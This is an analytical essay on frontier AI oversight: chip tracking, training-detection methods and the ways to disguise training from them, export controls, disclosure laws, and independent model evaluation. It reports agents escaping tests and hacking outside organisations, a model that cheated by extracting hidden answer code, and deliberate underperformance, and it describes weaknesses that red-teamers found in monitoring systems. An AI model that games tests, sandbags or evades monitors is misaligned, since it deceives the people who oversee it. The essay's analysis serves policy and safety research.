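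Cloud companies' billing records can help regulators detect large training runs. A customer that has rented tens of thousands of chips, joined by fast links, for several weeks has probably trained a large model. The records give only an upper limit on the size of the run, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. A customer can also divide its work among several cloud companies, and some of these companies build frontier models themselves, so they are not fully independent sources. European regulators face the added difficulty that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

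### Telling training from ordinary use

An inspector who has located every chip still has to find out whether the chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way for a company to prove what its training runs involved. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) Each chip would periodically store a hash of the model's weights in a log that the chip's owner can't alter. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The company would keep full snapshots of the weights, together with the training data and settings. An inspector would later read the hashes from some of the chips, ask for the matching snapshots, and re-run a few stretches of the training to check whether each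 snapshot leads to the next. Rounding differs slightly between runs, so the inspector would have to allow for small deviations.

The inspector can get a long way by sampling. Re-running ten one-hour stretches of a 65-day run takes only about 0.6% of the original compute. Similarly, if a share f of the company's chips took part in a forbidden run and the inspector examines n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one that did is about

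1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of chips were used in a training run that broke the rules, a random sample of 300 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the inspector has to draw the sample from a complete list of chips, so Shavit's proposal also included monitoring the supply chain. Erben and colleagues judged in 2025 that such a system could be highly effective but that the technology for it wasn't available yet.

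More recent research tries to recognise training from physical signs. In ordinary use of a model, the chip only runs calculations forwards, from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, and then a step that adjusts them. This sequence changes the chip's power use in a characteristic way.

Nvidia's chips already report measurements such as power draw, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine of these measurements once a second on nine kinds of chip, over 1,404 runs, and used them to build a program that detects training. It was right 98.2% of the time. They then tried to defeat the detector over five rounds, using 20 families of methods for disguising training. On families left out of the detector's training data, its accuracy averaged about 92%, but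 it was 43–87% in the hardest cases.

The detector also wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work. In a data centre with 100,000 chips that only serve customers, it might flag 3,000 of them at any moment. Since frontier training occupies thousands of chips for weeks, a regulator could wait for repeated alarms before acting. That would remove random errors, but not errors caused by permitted work that always resembles training.

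A more basic problem is that the measurements pass through software that the machine's owner controls. Rahman and Tajdari assume special hardware that stops the owner from turning off or forging the readings. This is less of a problem for a cloud company monitoring its customers, because the customers don't control the machine's operating system.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 so that they didn't have to rely on the owner's software. From five seconds of readings, their program could distinguish training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. Even when a disguise was new to the program, it detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth 48–88%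 of the time, or at least 98% after the researchers added a rule aimed at the moment when the model's weights change.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a single chip and from models of at most 21 billion parameters. Somebody would have to install and guard such probes throughout a data centre, probably with inspectors permanently on site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explores a less intrusive method, which uses the power consumption of the whole site. Training repeats the same steps, and the paper's detector looks for the rhythm this creates in power use. So far it has worked only with simulated data, and some other kinds of computing can produce a similar rhythm. Cloud companies could also provide network traffic as evidence, since the chips in a large run constantly exchange data.

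Some researchers would go further and build the limits into the chips. One proposal is a licence that the chip's owner has to renew regularly to keep the chip working. A more ambitious one, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would put a secure processor beside the AI chip to check its work against a set of rules and block whatever breaks them. The MIRI report notes that a strong version would make location checks unnecessary, because the rules would apply wherever the chip was.

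| Check | State of development in late 2026 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences and sale records | In use | Resale and remote use |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Companies already collect much of the data for billing | Work divided among several companies |
| Location by signal delay | Prototypes | Chips that don't answer |
| Logged snapshots and re-running | Proposal | Chips without a secure log |
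| Workload detection on the chip or its cable | Laboratory tests on one to eight chips | New disguises and, on the chip, forged readings |
| Workload detection from a whole site's power | Simulation | Training that looks like other work |
| FlexHEG | Early design | Chips made without it |

All the methods that look for training also depend on the distinction between training a model and running it, which is becoming less clear. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this distinction may become unreliable as models gain more ability from thinking longer at run time. Reinforcement learning already blurs it, because a model's practice attempts look much like ordinary use. A more direct objection is that loss of control can happen outside training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so even a perfect training detector in OpenAI's data centre would not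 have detected them.

### Export controls in practice

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and export controls are the only one of these tools with a real enforcement record. They aim to keep powerful chips from a rival and do not limit what American companies do with their own, but their record still shows how well a government can track chips around the world.

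Current tracking of AI chips isn't very good. In 2025 the think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle estimate is more than eight times the number of chips Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The wide range also suggests poor tracking, since a working registry would have let officials count the missing chips.

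The US government has also repeatedly changed its rules on which chips can be sold to China. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it allowed them again. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds.

The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), Commerce Department investigators began looking in 2024 into whether Megaspeed was routing chips to China. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and says it did so voluntarily. Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially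 telling'*, reports that Megaspeed wasn't on the entity list and that Nvidia says it had received no "is informed" letter. The case later moved to the Justice Department. No charges were public by 1 December 2026, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) noted that public records did not establish that any chips had been illegally diverted.

That day Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors for 11 hours. He said in his prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, though Meeks did not say they had gone through Megaspeed. According to the committee's Republican majority,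 Huang didn't know or couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or how it had vetted the company.

The Senate then held a public hearing on 3 December. Much of the press coverage was about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. The public record doesn't confirm that suspicion either. The location of the chips matters more for enforcement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged Huang over his earlier statement to Bloomberg that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed. An independent record of where the chips were would have settled much of this argument. Meeks also wants to know why the government didn't tell Nvidia about its concerns, and the Senate committee has summoned the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick,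 for 17 December.

A location check can't stop foreign developers from using chips remotely. In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips may be in the locations listed on their export papers. Only the cloud company that rents them out is well placed to know who is using them, so customer checks are the natural remedy.

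### The chip bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that shows whether they have gone to a forbidden destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that they could of course track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia hasn't commented, but his account is believable because the company is already working on its own location checks.

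The bill may be weaker than its name suggests. It would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including location signals, inspections and statements from companies. If the department chose only statements, it would again be relying on what companies report. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, criticises the wording on inspections. The committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner might have time to move chips in or out before the inspectors arrive. This criticism is sound, because the sampling calculation above depends on the owner being unable to rearrange the chips first. Rehman also objects to the deadlines, such as the full year that the department would have to impose the first requirement.

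Support for the bill grew during the Nvidia hearings. On 3 December, Scott endorsed a group of chip measures for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). By 8 December the House version contained the Chip Security Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, adds that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days.

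The Chip Security Act applies only to chips that go abroad, so it would not track chips in American data centres, where most of the leading AI companies train their models. To use chip tracking against loss of control, lawmakers would have to extend it to domestic owners, who have so far had little reason to object.

### Secrets, divided runs and old chips

Developers worry that monitoring would expose their trade secrets. Rahman and Tajdari reply that their method uses only physical measurements and never touches a model's weights, code or training data. That is true, but other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design and even recover its weights, so an inspector with a sensitive probe might learn far more than whether the chip is training. Inspectors could reduce this risk by using a deliberately cruder probe. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings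 a second, but their detector did almost as well with 1/256 as many. Nobody has yet shown that readings this coarse would protect trade secrets.

Location checks reveal little, since even the better of the two measurements above gives only a general area, and most proposals exempt consumer hardware. Chip owners may still see them as surveillance. Chips that stop working without a valid licence are more troubling, because whoever issues the licences, or steals the signing key, could shut down a foreign customer's data centre. Few governments would buy such chips from a rival if they had an alternative. Partly for this reason, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust.

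A developer could try to escape notice by splitting a training run among several cloud companies or data centres, each with too few chips to attract attention. Some researchers argue that regulators could still detect the run by combining the companies' records. Each company would have to recognise training on its own machines, so the error rates of the workload detectors matter here too. The companies, or their governments, would also have to share what they find.

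Old chips are harder to track because many owners would have no reason to install tracking firmware, and people holding smuggled chips would have good reason to refuse. The usual reply is that old chips will soon make up a small share of total computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the combined computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had tracking, untracked chips would make up half of the total after ten months and an eighth after two and a half years.

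However, a regulator who wants to prevent a dangerous training run should care more about the number of untracked chips than their share. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 untracked H100s could perform a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten days, regardless of how many other chips were tracked. Better algorithms would make the same chips more dangerous each year until they wore out. Location signals and built-in limits would not help inspectors find untracked chips. They would have to rely on satellite images, electricity records and employees willing to report what they saw.

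## Disclosure laws and fines

A registry of chips can show a government roughly how much computing a company does, but not how carefully it tests its models or what has recently gone wrong. Governments have mostly tried to learn this through disclosure laws, which require developers, under threat of a fine, to describe their safety practices and report serious incidents. By December 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had all passed such laws for frontier models, although New York's doesn't take effect until January 2027.

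| Law | Who it covers | What developers disclose | Who enforces it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Technical documents and serious incidents, mostly to officials | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above its compute threshold, with more duties for large companies | Safety framework and model reports to the public, incidents to the state | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
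| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California | Nearly the same, with a shorter deadline for incidents | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nearly the same as California | As in New York, plus independent audits | State authorities | $3 million for a repeat violation |

A safety framework is a developer's account of the severe risks it has considered and what it does about them. CSIS found that the stricter state bills failed, while the laws that passed require roughly what leading companies were already doing. These laws therefore matter most for a company that would otherwise do less than its competitors.

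### What developers have to tell

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, which reproduces the relevant part of the EU Act, lists four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

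Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention loss of control, but a voluntary code of practice makes it one of four risks that every signatory has to assess. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, and those that reject the code have to satisfy the Commission in some other way. Some companies' safety frameworks have a clause that lets them relax their safeguards if a competitor releases an unsafe model first. The AI Office told signatories in July that they could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

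California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a large developer must publish a framework covering its risk thresholds, precautions, model weight security and decisions about internal use. It must review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new model by the day of release. SB 53 is clearer than the EU Act about loss of control, because its definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

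SB 53's definition of an incident is much narrower. A developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and took place during a test of hacking skill, so OpenAI could have argued that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack. This gap is serious because regulators have little to learn from except near misses.

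California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. New York's Department of Financial Services can write more detailed rules, a power the Illinois law doesn't explicitly give to anyone.

A company can comply with a disclosure law without disclosing much. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, whose framework describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to demand the level of detail that xAI's competitors provide. SB 53 may even encourage vagueness, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and a framework with fewer specific commitments is harder to break.

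### China's rules

China has no single law for frontier models. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the Chinese public. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities, who can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

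In practice, officials can keep a model off the Chinese market, which gives them more power than California has under SB 53. But the assessments are largely about forbidden content. The measures also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they would not cover a research model like OpenAI's. A national framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control, but it is voluntary.

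On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. These standards could cover training and internal use, which the Interim Measures leave out.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

chance of detection × fine > gain from breaking the rule

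Dividing both sides by the fine shows that the chance of detection has to exceed the gain divided by the fine.

For a company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is €1.2 billion. If the company could gain €500 million by skipping a risk assessment and releasing its model a few weeks early, the fine would deter it only if the chance of detection were above about 42% (500 ÷ 1,200).

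The chance of detection here has to cover every step before the company pays. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires officials to find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, send it their preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If officials have a 70% chance of noticing the violation, a 70% chance of proving it and an 80% chance of winning in court, the chance that the company pays is 39%, and it can expect to profit from breaking the rule. If it expects to pay only half the maximum fine, that chance would have to exceed 83% to make the violation unprofitable.

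A fine capped at $1 million can't outweigh a larger gain from a violation, even if detection is certain. Anthropic spent $1 million on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes between July and September 2026, based on Epoch AI's estimate. California can fine each violation separately, but it would take 500 maximum fines to match a gain of $500 million.

Companies have reasons to comply besides avoiding fines. A published framework lets customers, journalists and investors compare developers, and a company caught lying in one may lose more from the damage to its reputation than from the fine. The European Commission can also order a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), and complying could cost far more than $1 million. These pressures are hard to include in the formula, and they too depend on somebody discovering the violation.

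Once the European Commission's inspectors suspect a problem, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets them demand the same access to a model as the developer's own employees have, including its weights and source code. They can also make the company switch off logging so that it can't watch what they do. But the Commission's AI Office is small. According to Pisonero Hernández, 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety before its new powers began. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

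With so few inspectors, regulators will often depend on employees to tell them where to look. The EU has set up a channel for whistleblowers. California and Illinois forbid companies from punishing employees who report certain dangers or violations, and require large developers to let employees raise concerns internally and anonymously. CSIS found no such protection in New York's law.

The formula also assumes that the company knows it is breaking a rule, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to recognise their own incidents. A fine for negligence can still help, because it makes better monitoring worth paying for. But the fine could also discourage a company from looking too hard for problems it would then have to report. The EU partly counters this by fining companies for incomplete or misleading answers to its questions.

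### Europe's first cases

The Commission gained powers to investigate and fine frontier developers on 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations. Officials said both companies had told the Commission before telling the public, according to a report carried by Euronext. Later that month the Commission sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, which was its first regulatory step under the Act, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

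OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Its questions cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

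In early December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only asked for information and was still assessing the replies. It had not found that either company broke the law.

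In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, a general consumer protection agency, sent both companies legal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Axios.

### Does the EU Act cover internal testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic have a plausible defence in Europe. The Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market or enters service. According to the preamble, the exclusion covers research aimed at a future product. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes from a test as having entered service.

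Bot Mutiny also quotes a Commission official's answer from the Euronews report. The official said that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. That is a sensible goal, but it is hard to find in the Act, which applies depending on what the company has done with the model. The exclusion for testing doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside.

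The Commission has a better argument if any of the models was already on sale in Europe, because the exclusion covers only work done before a model reaches the market. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, took part in the attack. Article 55 also expressly requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. These arguments would not settle whether the Act covers the internal research model, which did most of the damage.

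The Commission could argue that using that model inside the company counts as putting it into service. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defends this reading, with an exception for models that a company builds and uses only for scientific research. It reads the exception narrowly, so research meant to improve a product wouldn't qualify.

The European Commission's guidance, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), gives this reading some support. Under it, a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system that is in service, unless the model meets three conditions, one of which is that it doesn't pose systemic risk. A frontier model above the threshold will usually fail that condition, even if the company uses it only in-house.

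Still, a model that writes code for OpenAI's engineers is more clearly in service than one that is only taking a test. Apollo Research's arguments also depend on some connection to Europe, such as staff there who use the model or its output, and a purely American experiment might have no such connection. If the courts accept the companies' defence, legislators would have to amend the Act to cover accidents like those of July. SB 53 avoids this dispute because it explicitly mentions internal use, but its definition of an incident may be too narrow.

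### One national rule or many state laws

The main US disclosure laws are state laws, and many in Washington want federal law to override, or preempt, them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined ways to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

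In mid-2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of a narrower proposal, the Great American AI Act. It would put much of SB 53 into federal law. In return, it would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI systems after release, and could enforce general laws that apply to AI.

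The usual argument for a single national rule is that it spares companies from following many different ones. That burden is still modest because the three state laws are so similar, but it would grow if more states passed their own. Bullock, who opposes the draft's preemption clause, makes a stronger case for its federal rules. The Commerce Department has decades of experience writing detailed regulations, and the draft would let it set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, so a document as thin as xAI's might no longer be enough. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's body for testing frontier models. Bullock argues that a serious AI emergency would need federal intervention, and that the government can't build the necessary expertise in a few months.

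The draft would also fix part of the problem with incident reports. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft's definition of an incident doesn't require actual harm, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would be more likely to count. But it leaves out the state laws' clause on models that deceive their developers. The draft's fines are also still small for the largest companies. At $1 million a day, a violation would have to last about 500 days before the fine matched a gain of $500 million.

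Supporters of state laws can point out that these laws already exist, while Congress has repeatedly failed to agree on a replacement. States can also try different approaches, and others can copy the ones that work. The draft borrows from SB 53 almost word for word.

It is also unclear how many state laws the draft would override. Bullock found no existing preemption law that uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and expects courts to apply the phrase to more than the three frontier laws. A state law on chatbots, for example, might survive if it governs how companies offer them to the public, but not if it requires changes to how they are trained. Enforcement would depend on the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. If the department neglected the new law, states would have to wait three years before they could use their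 own laws instead.

Bullock would accept a federal law that overrides only the state laws it replaces, which seems a reasonable compromise. It would give companies a single set of disclosure rules and leave state laws on other subjects alone. Congress could also delay the preemption, keeping the state laws in force until CAISI has issued its regulations and hired the staff to enforce them.

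## Testing and auditing frontier models

A disclosure law gives officials a company's own account of its models, and that account may be wrong. After Claude models broke into outside systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" in the tests, rather than a sign of bad goals. A critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) says the company later retreated from this explanation, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. A regulator who wants an independent judgement needs someone outside the company to examine the model.

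That person has to find out whether the model could cause a catastrophe, whether it would try, and whether anyone would stop it. The risk is roughly the product of three probabilities:

risk = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(nobody stops it, if it tries)

If there is only a 1% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, the risk can't exceed 1%, even if nobody knows how the model would behave. Once the model is almost certainly able to cause one, the risk depends almost entirely on the other two numbers, which are much harder to measure.

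### How an assessment works

The evaluator and the company first agree on access. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, OpenAI let METR use the finished model and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. Evaluators want the second version because they learn little about whether a model could carry out an attack if it refuses to help with one. METR could also read the model's raw written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire about risk. METR used the model over the internet and never had access to its weights. Evaluators need other kinds of access to check a company's written safety argument. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents and written answers and let METR interview staff.

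Tests for dangerous capabilities give the model hard tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network or doing AI research. To find the upper limit of a model's abilities, evaluators need tasks it fails, and these are running out. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested before had solved. METR couldn't set an upper limit, so it used past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic to judge that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

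Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability also no longer separate strong models from stronger ones, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's document. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as well.

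Cheating can make a test score meaningless. METR usually rates a model by the length of software task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled human would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's final rating depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. A model could also deliberately underperform, which would make it look safer than it is.

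Tests of behaviour put a model in a situation where it could break a rule and record what it does. A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. In the British exercise that went wrong in July, five models never acted against real people, but they shared 44 runs, or about nine each if AISI divided them evenly. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs. A model exactly as bad would have about a 12% chance of getting through nine runs without a fault:

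(34 ÷ 43)⁹ ≈ 0.12

More test runs help, but detecting rare behaviour takes a great many. After n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (at 95% confidence). After a thousand such runs, it could be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures if the company's agents carry out a million tasks.

The calculation also assumes that the model would behave the same way in real use as in testing. Models often suspect they are being tested, and METR (2026) argued in March that this may have weakened Anthropic's results. So no agreed test shows that a model is controllable. Testers can prove that a model sometimes disobeys, but a pass shows only that the model obeyed under the conditions they thought of.

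Making test conditions more realistic can be dangerous. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like the work agents do.

Evaluators then examine the safeguards, ideally by attacking them. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. In October METR reported that one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had also found new weaknesses in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. If one or two people can do this in three weeks, thousands of capable agents might well be able to do it too.

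Finally, the company may have a say in whether the evaluator's report is published. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. This power makes favourable reports less informative, because readers can't know whether the company has blocked unfavourable ones. METR had more freedom in a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It did not need the companies' approval for the public version of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But participation was voluntary, and xAI did not take part.

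### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. The most capable model, "Model 2", was for internal use only and slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". METR published its review of the part on misalignment on 20 October.

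The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, saw only the internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none affected a conclusion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the low rating by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do great harm. It also argues that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment across all its behaviour without Anthropic having noticed. If a model did have such misalignment, the report judges that the company's safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

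A lot therefore depends on the claim that no such hidden misalignment exists. Anthropic supports it with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It judges hidden misalignment "unlikely" based on two of these and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two, but "very unlikely" overall. Combining the evidence in this way is reasonable if the four kinds are independent, but they may not be. A model that is good at hiding its aims could pass the behaviour tests, and a similar predecessor could have misled Anthropic in the same way.

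METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It relied on the first number in the formula and had little confidence in the other two. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

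METR had reached a similar verdict in May about another part of Anthropic's previous report. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion.

An argument that relies on models' limited abilities also goes out of date quickly. The October review covers models as they stood on 15 July, and in the three months between, METR tested a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, before its release. Regulators who rely on such reviews will usually be reading about models that are no longer the newest.

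### Evaluators inside the companies

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and can use internal tools much as an employee would. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has given up its veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

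Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants outsiders to see that material and report their conclusions. It works with the evaluator METR, and also with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. When the update was published, the leading AI companies had already promised in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

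In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can examine | What the company can do to the published report |
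|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Approve or block it |
| METR's review of Anthropic's report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Redact or veto it |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee can | Require narrow redactions, with no veto |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

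The agreed scope of an assessment could matter more than the rules on publication. An assessor allowed to examine only a company's monitoring might never see a dangerous training run, even if it can publish freely about what it examines.

Redactions described as narrow can also turn out to be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the report, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The terms let METR disclose the removal and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, so it included a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

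Anthropic said that the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. This is a fair reason, since speeding them up would add to the danger. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't check because they can't see it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said when the arrangement began that access, expertise and tests that others can repeat all matter.

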